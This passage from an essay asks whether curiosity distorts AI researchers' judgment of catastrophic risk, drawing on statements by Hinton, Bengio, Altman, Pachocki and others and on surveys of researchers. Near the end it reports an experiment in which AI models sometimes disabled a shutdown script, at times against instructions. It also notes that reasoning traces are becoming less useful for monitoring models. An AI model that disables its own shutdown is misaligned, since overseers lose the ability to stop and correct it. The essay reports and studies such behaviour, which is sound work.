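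Curiosity may even make people more alert to some interruptions. *The Role of Stimulus Uncertainty and Curiosity in Attention Control* describes experiments in which people searched for a target while cues suddenly appeared on the screen. The cues drew their attention more strongly when they were more uncertain about what they would find, but not when the search was only made harder. If the result generalised, a fascinated researcher might notice a warning light sooner than a bored colleague. It would not help her notice a problem that gives no sudden signal, such as the project's original purpose having lapsed.

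An experiment on postponement would have to last for weeks. One could give some teams an absorbing technical problem and others a tedious one, change the facts halfway through so that the work became pointless, and record how long each team took to ask whether to continue. If the absorbed teams took longer to ask than equally busy but bored teams, fascination would explain the delay.

### From students to experts

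In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* (2016), Hsee himself draws the connection to science, asking whether people develop weapons of mass destruction partly out of curiosity, "without sufficient attention to potential risks". The question is reasonable, but experiments with shock pens can't settle it. The live pens gave about 60 volts, and the students could safely assume that a university would not let them be seriously harmed. They were also risking only themselves. Most people are more careful with other people's lives than with their own comfort, although future harm to strangers can also be easier to forget than an electrode on one's own wrist.

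The students also had little to gain. Learning how a magician hid a card is worth almost nothing, while learning how to build a powerful AI system may be worth a great deal. The small reward makes the experiments stronger evidence that curiosity is powerful, but they do less to show that following it is a mistake. The students were almost certainly making the wrong choice, but a scientist who accepts a danger to gain important knowledge may be making the right one.

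More time could make judgments of risk better or worse. People relied more on feeling to judge risk when they had to hurry, so experts who deliberate for years should do better than students with a few seconds. But a researcher's attachment to her work also grows over those years, along with her salary and friendships, and that could distort her judgment. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't separate these two effects.

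Expertise does not clearly help either, because it comes from feedback. Chess players lose games and engineers see bridges fall, but nobody has practised estimating the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe and then found out how often they were right. It is also unclear whether scientists are more at risk than other people because they are more curious. Hsee and Ruan call science "a community with high curiosity", but Yagi and colleagues found that people who reported more curiosity were no more likely to look.

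Even with better samples, these experiments could miss the desire to build a technically sweet design, because their participants were trying to find something out rather than make something.

AI companies could test their own staff for this distortion. Before each large training run, researchers would privately record their estimate of the chance of a dangerous result, the level of risk at which they would stop, and how elegant they found the method. Outside evaluators with no stake in the project would make their own estimates from the same evidence, and everyone would repeat the exercise after the run. If, run after run, the researchers who found the method elegant lowered their risk estimates more than the outsiders did, the company would have good evidence that those researchers were talking themselves into feeling safe. This test would probably catch distortion that an interview would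 miss.

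## What do AI researchers say draws them to the work?

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2015 that AI research was too sweet to give up, and ten years later he still thought curiosity drove most researchers. The researchers who spoke out in 2026, when they believed the danger was close, mostly gave other reasons. Some said the race would go on without them, and others said a careful company had to lead it. Many of them also rated the danger very high, so fascination has not obviously lowered their estimates. It is harder to tell whether they keep working because they think they should or even though they think they shouldn't.

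### Gadget worshippers and compulsive programmers

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he complained about "gadget worshippers", who he thought admired machines for being faster and more accurate than humans and were impatient with humans for being unpredictable. He also suspected another motive, though he admitted it was hard to prove in any particular case. He thought people facing a dangerous decision want to shift responsibility for it to someone or something else, such as a machine that nobody fully understands. He compared this to giving blank cartridges to some members of a firing squad.

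Neither motive is much like the one Oppenheimer described. A gadget worshipper loves what the finished machine does for him and may not care whether its design is clever.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described "compulsive programmers" in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was alarmed by how seriously people took it. His compulsive programmers were rumpled young men who sat at the computer for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch, and he compared them to gamblers. He thought a professional programmer wants to solve a problem, while a compulsive one wants to be at the computer and needs a problem as an excuse. He thought much of the attraction was power, because a programmer creates a small universe and writes its laws. Freeman Dyson felt a similar pleasure in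 the power of nuclear weapons, and Stanley Frankel's preoccupation with making a tabulator print arctangents at Los Alamos looks like the same compulsion.

Weizenbaum did not accuse these programmers of endangering anybody. Elsewhere in the book, he made a graver charge against people who believe that a technology will arrive whatever anyone does. He called that belief a "tranquilizer of the conscience" because people who hold it no longer feel responsible for what they build.

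### Hinton and the prospect of discovery

Hinton made his remark to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at a conference at the Royal Society in London, according to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom. Bostrom had recently published *Superintelligence*, which argues that AI could wipe out humanity. Hinton, who worked at Google, told him that he did not expect AI before 2070 and that he was in "the camp that is hopeless". When Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, Hinton said that political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that he believed agencies such as the National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton replied, with an awkward smile, that he could offer the usual arguments but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is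 too sweet".

Hinton's remark is closer to overriding than anything Oppenheimer told the Gray board. Hinton had just named a harm he expected, and although he had arguments for carrying on, he did not offer them as his reason. He also spoke of discovery, while Oppenheimer was talking about a device he already expected to work. So Hinton's remark is a better example of excessive curiosity than the one it echoes. But he made it over the noise of a conference breaking up, and people sometimes answer an awkward question by making themselves sound worse than they are.

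Hinton was thinking of oppression rather than extinction. When Khatchadourian asked him a few minutes later whether people could control an AI, he compared it to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said it can happen with a baby and its mother, but less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He already doubted that humans would stay in charge, but the doubt was easy for him to live with because he would be 122 in 2070.

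Hinton may have expected human-level AI so late because a distant date made his work easier to live with. In a poll of AI researchers that Bostrom had run, the median respondent gave even odds of it by 2050, two decades before Hinton's date. But someone in love with his field would more naturally expect it to succeed early, so it is just as likely that Hinton was simply wrong, as most people were.

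Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told Cade Metz of The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Metz reported that Hinton had stopped paraphrasing Oppenheimer when people asked about the danger. Instead, he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he had not done the work, somebody else would have. Hinton had dismissed "the usual arguments" in 2015, and he called this one an excuse even as he relied on it, so he seems never to have found it very convincing.

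Hinton seems to have stopped defending his work as "technically sweet" once he thought the danger was near. If so, the pull of the work outweighed a distant danger but not a close one. But he was also 75, and said at the time that he was getting too old for detailed technical work. A 30-year-old researcher who had just decided the danger was near would have had much more to give up.

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that short-term profits drive the research for tech company owners, while researchers want to solve problems "that have their curiosity" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*). He said researchers do not start by asking what the future of humanity will be, and instead have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos.

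Hinton is describing researchers who pursued little goals and put off thinking about the consequences, which is probably how he and his colleagues worked for decades. This is less clearly a criticism, since somebody teaching a computer to tell cats from dogs in 1995 had no obligation to consider the fate of humanity first. The little goals became a problem when the field started to produce systems that people had good reason to fear. Hinton's examples don't show whether researchers at the frontier companies still think that way.

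### Altman's paraphrase and Bengio's essay

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also paraphrased Oppenheimer in a New York Times profile that Metz published in March 2023, saying, "Technology happens because it is possible." He pointed out that he and Oppenheimer have the same birthday. When a film about Oppenheimer came out that summer, Altman complained online that it would not inspire a generation of children to become physicists.

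Altman's version leaves out people. Oppenheimer's rule was about scientists who go ahead first and argue afterwards, so someone is still responsible. If technology simply happens, nobody's fascination matters and nobody decided anything. This idea is closer to Oppenheimer's 1945 "organic necessity" speech, and closer still to the belief that Weizenbaum called a tranquilliser. It is also untrue as stated, since people leave many possible things unbuilt. Altman is an executive and investor rather than a researcher, so his remark is weak evidence of what attracts scientists to the work.

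Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. In August 2023 he published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay about how people who have given their careers to AI want to feel that they are doing good, which makes it hard for them to accept that their work might contribute to a disaster. He had known about the arguments for catastrophic risk for years without taking them very seriously, and changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT appeared.

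Of these statements, Bengio's comes closest to admitting distorted judgment, and he can compare his views before and after ChatGPT. But he attributes the distortion to something like pride rather than curiosity. A researcher who found AI tedious but had worked on it for thirty years because he thought it useful would have the same reason to look away. The comparison also can't isolate the bias, because ChatGPT was new evidence that would have led an unbiased researcher to raise his estimate too.

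### Coxon's answer to the obvious question

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and posted seven messages. Most researchers who have left AI companies with public warnings worked on safety, but Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, so he helped build the abilities he came to fear. One of his messages addresses the question people usually ask, which is why the builders are still building AI if they really believe it could kill everyone.

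Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic understand the stakes, he wrote, but "they are locked in a race to get there first" because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly. The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* reprints an interview in which he told Time magazine that more people at OpenAI than at Anthropic were there just for money or had not really thought about the stakes. He also described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who agreed with him about the danger but stayed. They had accepted that the race was happening, he said, and thought the best thing they could do was to keep working and make their own work as safe as possible.

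None of this mentions curiosity. At Stanford two months later, Coxon blamed money. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports him saying that the companies want to go as fast as possible and give only "lip service" to slowing down, to keep their employees from leaving en masse. He was talking there about what companies want, which reveals little about what their researchers enjoy.

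His description of OpenAI sounds like postponement, while at Anthropic he seems to describe people acting on an argument they accept. But according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he also said there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. Such paranoia would lead people to overestimate how reckless their rivals are, so they could see the danger of AI clearly and still talk themselves into building it faster.

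Coxon is a good witness in one respect, because speaking out cost him money. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, the company he criticised more harshly. He is a less reliable witness to how thousands of other people feel. He also had a reason to choose explanations that a public campaign could act on, since a government can slow a race, but it is hard to see what it could do about researchers who love their work.

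Time also asked whether he regretted his own part. "Definitely", he said, though he added that the world had looked very different three years earlier and that it takes time "to fully internalize emotionally" that there is a decent chance of the whole thing going wrong. He does not say whether interest in the work delayed that feeling. It may have, or he may have been slow, as people are, to feel a danger he could describe quite well. He is still not entirely against people joining AI companies. He told the Stanford audience that technically minded students had about a year left to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, after which "it's all politics for all of us".

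### The people who agreed with him and stayed

Several of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him publicly. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in one of these replies. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps in the next few years, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Axios printed the replies together in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, pointed out that Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. Semafor reported that Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who warned that most people could die, announced at the same time that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety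 team to reduce the risk.

Marks's remark about seniority is some evidence against the idea that fascination makes the danger look smaller. If years of absorbing work dulled people's fear, the longest-serving staff should be the calmest, but his impression was the reverse. There are other possible explanations, such as that senior people see the newest models first. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI to set up a more cautious company, so its most senior people may have been worried before they started. But Marks is in daily contact with these people, so his impression carries some weight.

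Critics say that frightening claims make a product sound powerful, raise a company's value and invite rules that favour the companies already in the lead, which gives all of these people a possible reason to exaggerate. Hubinger's and Marks's posts are hard to explain that way, since both supported a man who had just called their employer irresponsible. Coxon wrote that, if anything, executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them in private.

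### Pachocki's night at the office

Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by its chief scientist. *An Alien Mind* gives the fullest account by anyone in such a position of why a person might continue the work. The account begins in mid-2023, when a project called RLSlow gave the first results that convinced Pachocki that OpenAI could scale up "reasoning models", which work through a problem in a chain of written steps before they answer. Pachocki and a colleague stayed at the office that night, thinking about "the sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetime, rather than about benchmark scores or products. They wondered how to alert everybody else.

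If Pachocki remembers it correctly, this was quite unlike the evening after the first atomic test, when Feynman sat on a jeep and played the drums. The two researchers in the office took no pleasure in their success, which prompted them to ask about danger. They still followed the order in Oppenheimer's rule, because they asked only after the thing worked.

They did act on the worry to some extent. Pachocki writes that they saw at the same time that the written steps might let people follow a model's reasoning and catch bad intentions. OpenAI hid those steps from users when it released its first reasoning model, so that nobody would have a reason to train them to look respectable. Pachocki now says the company can rely on this method less and less, partly because newer models can think better without writing anything down.

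In the essay, Pachocki gives two reasons for carrying on. The first is that, around 2017, people at OpenAI concluded that more computing power was the main source of progress, and that getting much more of it was "the only way for us to be at the frontier of AI research" and to influence what very capable AI would do to the world. Pachocki also defends OpenAI's present focus on getting AI to do AI research as the only way to remain at the frontier. The second reason, which Pachocki calls the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, is that people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to protect computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent new protective measures.

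Neither is a confession of fascination, and Pachocki rejects the idea of "racing forward at all costs". According to the essay, no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but the company does not prioritize this because automating AI research and alignment seems more urgent. This suggests some resistance to the pull of a technically sweet problem, since mathematics would be an obvious temptation for people who enjoy elegant problems.

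Staying at the frontier lets a company shape what happens there, but it also makes the frontier move faster. The argument from influence works only if the company gains more from the first effect than it loses from the second, and Pachocki does not compare them. Someone who wanted above all to see what the next model could do would find "we must remain at the frontier" comfortable to believe, but so would someone who had compared the two effects carefully and concluded that influence mattered more.

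### Off the record

Public statements are imperfect evidence of motive, because researchers may have stopped mentioning their fascination while still feeling it. In 2015 a distinguished scientist could admit to finding AI research too sweet with no more than an awkward smile. The same admission would have sounded monstrous in September 2026, in the week when Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people. Huamani (2026) also notes, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

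The journalist Jasmine Sun has tried to get around this by interviewing researchers at the frontier companies off the record, for an hour at a time. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all of them had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old and thought there would not be many jobs left. Their reasons for continuing to build AI anyway included optimism about what it would do for humanity, a belief that it was coming regardless, and a wish to secure their own future in case everyone else ended up in a "permanent underclass".

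Curiosity is missing from that summary too, and here nobody had a reputation to protect. But Sun's sample was not random (some of her subjects were friends), and researchers may think their interest in the work is too obvious to mention.

Sun also met a few people who were indifferent to whether humans stay in control, or would even prefer that AI took over. On a walk with her, one influential person said he was a lot more interested in what the AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun does not think such views are common in the companies. She suspects that some people hold them for intellectual reasons and that others find the machines' future a more interesting thought experiment.

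This is the closest example in the record to what Thomas Hurka would call a vice of disproportion. The man on the walk was less interested in any danger to people, though he had not misjudged it. Asking him to estimate the risk would not reveal this, because his estimate could be accurate.

### What the surveys add

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers' views on catastrophe, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. Depending on the wording of the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer to most versions was 5%. About two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly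 half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

So Hubinger is not unusual. Long before the alarms of 2026, a large share of the people publishing AI research believed the danger was serious and went on publishing. Worried researchers may be over-represented, since the response rate was 15% and they had more reason to fill in the form. Grace and colleagues asked for forecasts, not motives, so their figures can show that researchers commonly keep publishing despite their worries, but not why.

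Severin Field studied 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of catastrophe. The experts' opinions fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in AI safety that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as gaining resources and not being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind.

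That result would fit if researchers were putting off reading about the danger because they were busy with their own problems. It would fit equally well if they had heard the gist, thought it silly, and saw no reason to learn the vocabulary. A one-time survey cannot distinguish these explanations, and 111 people is a small sample of a large field.

Informed outsiders also disagree about the risk from AI, which makes it hard to use their estimates to judge those of insiders. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published an exercise in which 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, spent eight weeks debating each other. By the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1%. Most of the sceptics were skilled general forecasters who were not building AI. An AI researcher who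 says 4% could be far too calm or far too anxious by comparison, and nobody can yet say how much fascination has shifted her estimate.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and reported in 2025 that those researchers were much more likely than the British public to think AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The affect heuristic, people's tendency to judge something safer because they like it, could contribute to that gap. So could knowing more about the benefits, or having chosen the career because of them.

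### Overriding, or a considered argument?

The simple kind of distortion does not fit people like Hubinger and Marks. If fascination had lowered their estimates of the risk of extinction, we would not expect those estimates to still be above 10%. The estimates may have started at 30%, but then fascination has done little to reassure them.

The pull of the work overrides researchers' judgment only if they think they ought to stop, and hardly any of them say they do. Coxon's resigned colleagues thought that concentrating on their work was the best thing they could do, and Christiano took a new job at an AI company because of the danger. That sounds like an argument, perhaps a considered one. Hinton is the exception, because in 2015 he gave a reason for continuing that he did not regard as a justification.

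The argument holds even if a safety researcher makes only a small difference. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Almost no salary, friendship or moral objection to working for a reckless industry could outweigh that, so she would be right to stay even if she hated the work.

But she cannot measure a tenth of a percentage point. Her presence might equally make things worse by the same amount, if she lends the company respectability or helps it move faster. Pachocki writes that progress in alignment has generally been "very intertwined" with progress in AI as a whole, and cites the training from human feedback that made the early AI assistants possible. If the true figures are 10% with her and 9.9% without her, the same calculation would favor leaving.

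So fascination could lead a researcher to overrate how much good she does by staying, even if her estimate of the overall danger is frank and accurate. If she is asked only about the danger, her answer would hide this distortion and make her seem admirably honest. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that Anthropic looks great to people who believe the problems of AI safety are hard but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim if the problems are much harder than that. A researcher's view of her own contribution therefore depends heavily on how hard she thinks her problem is, and people who are enjoying a problem tend to feel that they are making progress.

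Coxon objected along these lines, writing that trying to solve alignment at top speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". No one who replied claimed to have that confidence. The people who replied may have had reasons to stay without having looked very hard for reasons to leave.

The argument "If I don't do it, somebody else will" also works better for some researchers than for others. It shows at most that leaving would make no difference, so a person who makes models more capable can use it to argue that staying does no harm, but not that it does any good. A person who makes models safer can say that her replacement might care less. Coxon, who trained models, left, while Hubinger and Marks, who work on keeping models under control, stayed even though they agreed with nearly everything he said about the danger.

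## Is curiosity the right thing to blame?

Curiosity probably does not make AI companies race each other. A researcher's fascination with her work does not show that she is wrong about the danger, but it gives outsiders a reason to trust her reassurances less. Some researchers may also have too little curiosity about what their work will do to other people.

### Money, status and the race

If every AI researcher lost interest in the subject tonight, most would probably still go to work in the morning, because they would have salaries, colleagues to impress, and rivals who would carry on without them. If those reasons are enough to keep people building a technology they fear, we don't need curiosity to explain why they do it.

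Plenty of evidence supports the other motives. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of researchers who can command extraordinary pay and who keep moving between companies. Some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Others think that AI will soon automate much of their work and that they have only a few years to sell their expertise. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that newcomers to Anthropic care more about the money than the mission. Newport accepts that commercial pressure may have contributed to the reckless experiment that ended in the Hugging Face attack. But after talking to people connected with the companies, he puts more of the blame on their faith in superintelligence.

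Researchers' job choices don't show which of these motives drives them, because the most advanced companies satisfy nearly all of them. Woo, in *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction*, reports that sought-after researchers consider more than the size of an offer, and quotes the question, "Why would you go to a less advanced lab just for money?" A curious person might well ask that, but so might somebody who wanted fame or expected the leading company's shares to rise. Lilian Weng's move in 2026 is slightly better evidence. She left Thinking Machines, a start-up she had co-founded, and reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on AI that helps to improve AI. She seems to have chosen technical work over rank, but she also said that being a co-founder was damaging her health.

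The decades when neural networks brought little money or prestige make a better test. Geoffrey Hinton began graduate work on the subject in 1972, three years after a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had convinced most of the field that neural networks were nonsense. He told Communications of the ACM for *Neural Net Worth* that people thought he was "completely crazy". Yann LeCun discovered Hinton's work partly through a paper written in coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks. Interest revived in the 1980s, but LeCun said in a later interview with Communications of the ACM that people "abandoned the whole idea" between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept going. Bengio was drawn by the hope of finding something general about intelligence that would explain human minds and also let people build intelligent machines.

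Pay and competition can't explain why Hinton and a few others kept working on neural networks after most researchers had left. The belief that others would build the technology anyway can't explain it either, because so few others were trying. Hinton later consoled himself with that belief, but it is least convincing for those years. Somebody would probably have come back to neural networks once computers were fast enough, though perhaps years later.

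This test has limits. Journalists interviewed these three because they had won computing's highest prize, and journalists seldom interview people who were just as stubborn about a worse idea. The three may also have been driven by an ambition to prove everybody wrong. And they had no fear of catastrophe to overcome, because their programs could barely recognise handwriting. So the lean years show that curiosity can keep some people working without other rewards, but not that it can make them ignore a danger.

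Curiosity does little to keep most researchers in a field. Neural networks were surely as intriguing in 2000 as in 1990, but most researchers left the field. Money and rivalry had brought many of them in. According to Communications of the ACM, Japan announced a large computing programme in the 1980s, Americans worried about being left behind, and "soon funding was flowing once again".

Other motives therefore explain the size and speed of the race better than curiosity does, but they explain less about individuals. A company's fear of its competitors does not explain why a scientist with more money than she can spend still works on Sundays. Individual researchers' motives matter a good deal because few people can do the work, which is why companies fight over those who can.

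### A fascinated person can be right

Telling a researcher "you only think it's safe because you love the work" does not show that the work is unsafe. That argument commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. Nadia, the hypothetical researcher whose estimate of the risk fell from 10% to 4%, may have grown to like her project more and also found good evidence that it was safe. Anyone who thinks she is wrong has to find the mistake in her evidence.

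The history of neural networks supports her. In 1980 a critic could have dismissed neural networks by saying that Hinton believed in them because he was infatuated. That might have been true of Hinton, but the critic would still have been wrong about neural networks. LeCun says that experimental results, not theorems, finally convinced the doubters.

A critic who can follow Nadia's arguments should therefore answer them. But most people who need to know about the danger can't follow them, and have to decide how far to trust her. They can't check her record either. As Bengio points out, nobody has experience of machines more intelligent than people, so there are no statistics about which ones are safe. Her motives then matter, because they affect how likely she is to say "it's safe" when it isn't.

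A made-up example shows how much this could matter. A government minister thinks a project's risk is equally likely to be above or below 5%, and asks an expert which it is.

- *An impartial expert* says "below" 90% of the time when the risk really is below 5%, and 20% of the time when it is above. Her "below" is 4.5 times as likely if it is true, so hearing it should raise the minister's confidence that the risk is below 5% from 50% to about 82%.
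- *A fascinated expert* says "below" 95% of the time when the risk is below 5%, and 70% of the time when it is above. Her "below" is only about 1.4 times as likely if it is true, so the minister's confidence should rise only to about 58%.

The minister still has some reason to believe the fascinated expert, but much less. Asking ten of her colleagues may not help much. If they all picked up the same reassuring argument in the same office, they will all make the same mistake, and their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion.

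If the fascinated expert instead says "above", the minister should be about 86% confident that the risk is above 5%, close to the 89% that an impartial expert's warning would justify. People inclined to call their work safe rarely call it dangerous without a reason. So if fascination does bias the people who build AI, that is a reason to discount their reassurances but take their warnings seriously.

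Nobody knows how large the discount should be. In Lau and colleagues' gambling experiment, curiosity did not change people's estimates of odds they could see, and no one has measured its effect on an expert who has to guess the odds. Nadia can also earn back trust by giving outsiders evidence they can check without relying on her.

### Does the motive matter if the work turns out well?

Consequentialists judge actions by their results. They would welcome an AI that cured most diseases and stayed under control even if its makers had been showing off or having fun, and they would not think it any less bad for AI to kill everyone because its makers had the purest motives. A consequentialist might therefore say that arguing about researchers' characters wastes time that people could spend deciding which systems to build, and how fast.

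Blame might also make things worse. If Bengio is right that researchers avoid thinking about the danger partly to protect their good opinion of themselves, accusing them of a vice gives them another reason to avoid it.

But consequentialists have to act before they know the consequences, and one thing they can observe in advance is how people behave. Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on his 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. They disagreed about how a careful person should respond to a small chance of something enormous. Anyone deciding which of them should run a dangerous experiment would have wanted to know their views on this, and could have learned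 them years before the result.

Knowing researchers' motives also helps predict which policies would work. A treaty that slowed every company equally would let researchers who carry on only because of the race slow down too. It would not satisfy someone fascinated by the problem itself, who might look for a loophole or a country that had not signed. A government that wanted to slow AI down would therefore have good consequentialist reasons to find out how many researchers of each kind there were.

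This reply works only if people's traits predict what they will do. Situationist psychologists doubt that they do, and in the picture experiments by Yagi and colleagues, questionnaires about curiosity did not predict who would look at the unpleasant animals. A consequentialist could fairly ignore general opinions about a researcher's character and ask what she did the last time a safety test held up her work. Her past behavior is a better guide to what she will do, and using it doesn't require blaming her.

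### Safety researchers are curious too

If curiosity corrupts people's judgment, it should also corrupt the judgment of people who study the dangers of AI, because many of them love puzzles too. Some even argue that this love of puzzles improves their work. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask how a machine should reason when it is part of the world it acts on. Someone playing a video game is outside the game, but a robot deciding whether to rewrite its own program has to reason about itself.

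One of their puzzles is about a program that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what each choice would earn, and takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. It ends up taking the $5, for the following reason:

1. Suppose the program found a proof that taking the $5 earns $5 and taking the $10 earns nothing. It would then take the $5.
2. In logic, a statement of the form "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. Since the program doesn't take the $10, it is true that "if it takes the $10, it earns nothing".
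3. So a proof of the strange claim would make the claim true, and the program can work this out.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that if you can prove that a proof of some claim would make it true, then you can prove the claim itself.
5. The program therefore finds the proof, if it searches for long enough, and takes the $5.

This problem is technically sweet and has no obvious use. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect a real AI system to cause a disaster by picking the wrong bill. They present their subject as an intellectual puzzle and say that research of this kind starts from "curiosity and confusion" instead of working backwards from what a safe system would need. Their ultimate reason for doing it is the fear that people will build very powerful systems while still confused about what an agent is. But they think curiosity has a practical advantage, because people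 who want a useful answer quickly are tempted to rely on shaky premises, while curious people go back and check their assumptions. They do not test this view, but if they are right, curiosity sometimes protects people from distortion.

Other safety researchers have found curiosity less helpful. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, argues that curiosity is valuable for finding new ideas, but that curiosity-driven work takes up more of the field than it deserves because researchers enjoy it so much. The team admits to sharing a bias towards fancy, satisfying methods. It had cut back its own work on sparse autoencoders, a popular technique for splitting a model's internal activity into meaningful parts, partly because the technique didn't seem useful enough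 to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory, gave a friendly reply at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) tells how Galileo showed the Venetian senators distant ships through his telescope, then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use. A reader objected that Galileo was pursuing great questions about the heavens, not idle curiosity. Bau agreed and edited the essay to say more about those questions. So Bau and Nanda's team both think that curiosity needs an important question, and disagree mostly about how soon it should have to prove its worth.

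None of this suggests that curiosity is a vice in general. The important difference between the safety researcher and the team that wants to train a much larger model on Monday is what they have to do to satisfy their curiosity. The researcher who spends a year on the $5 puzzle may waste the year but puts nobody in danger, while the team has to create a model that might be dangerous.

#### Can people become too fond of disaster?

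Curiosity can still bias safety researchers' judgment. A story in which a machine outwits everyone can be as elegant as any design, and people who find such stories gripping are more likely to spend their careers studying them.

Nanda's team describes a case that could easily have fed this bias. They gave AI models a series of maths problems and told them that they would be shut down partway through. Sometimes a model disabled the shutdown script, occasionally even after the instructions had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the reasoning that Google's Gemini model wrote and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. The simplest method had been enough to rule out the more exciting explanation, that the model was trying to stay alive. Other alarming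 cases may not be the result of confusion, and the Hugging Face attack did real harm.

The University College London survey of AI researchers from summer 2024 also suggests that safety specialists are unusual. When researchers were asked to write down the one thing about AI that most worried them, only 3% named existential risk, while 5% named hype (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the focus on speculative dangers. They also complain that the best-known earlier survey, by Grace and colleagues, came from an organisation concerned with existential risk and asked people to estimate the probability of extinction. But the two surveys are compatible, because someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could still worry more about fake news, which is already a problem.

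The suspicion that alarm is good for business has some history. Merchant (2026) recalls in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* that the computer scientist John McCarthy admitted to coining the phrase "artificial intelligence" while trying to raise money for a summer study in 1956. But companies could profit from a frightening story even if it were true.

Outsiders should therefore give less weight to warnings from people who are fascinated by disaster and to reassurance from people who are fascinated by the machines. Doing so doesn't justify a moderate view, because the truth could still be at either extreme. Outsiders learn more from people who reach conclusions they would rather not believe.

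### Too much curiosity, or too little?

Some critics could say that the medieval moralists were wrong to blame curiosity, and that AI researchers were not curious enough. Bengio's essay is the best evidence for this. He describes most of his career as a "pure pursuit of knowledge" and says it never crossed his mind to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous. Even after reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI, he went on feeling good about his work and "looking the other way". He now recommends more curiosity, especially about one's own mistakes and why other people disagree.

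Field's survey fits this account. A third of the experts had never heard of the problem of aligning AI with human aims or had heard only the name, and 63% knew as little about instrumental convergence. But only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part. The safety researchers, in turn, knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, though there were only about ten of them and most came from a single fellowship programme.

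If researchers are too curious, the remedy is to hold them back, but if they are not curious enough, it is to give them more to wonder about. Both descriptions seem to fit Bengio equally well. His attention was limited, and if he gave all of it to the principles of intelligence, he had none left for the consequences.

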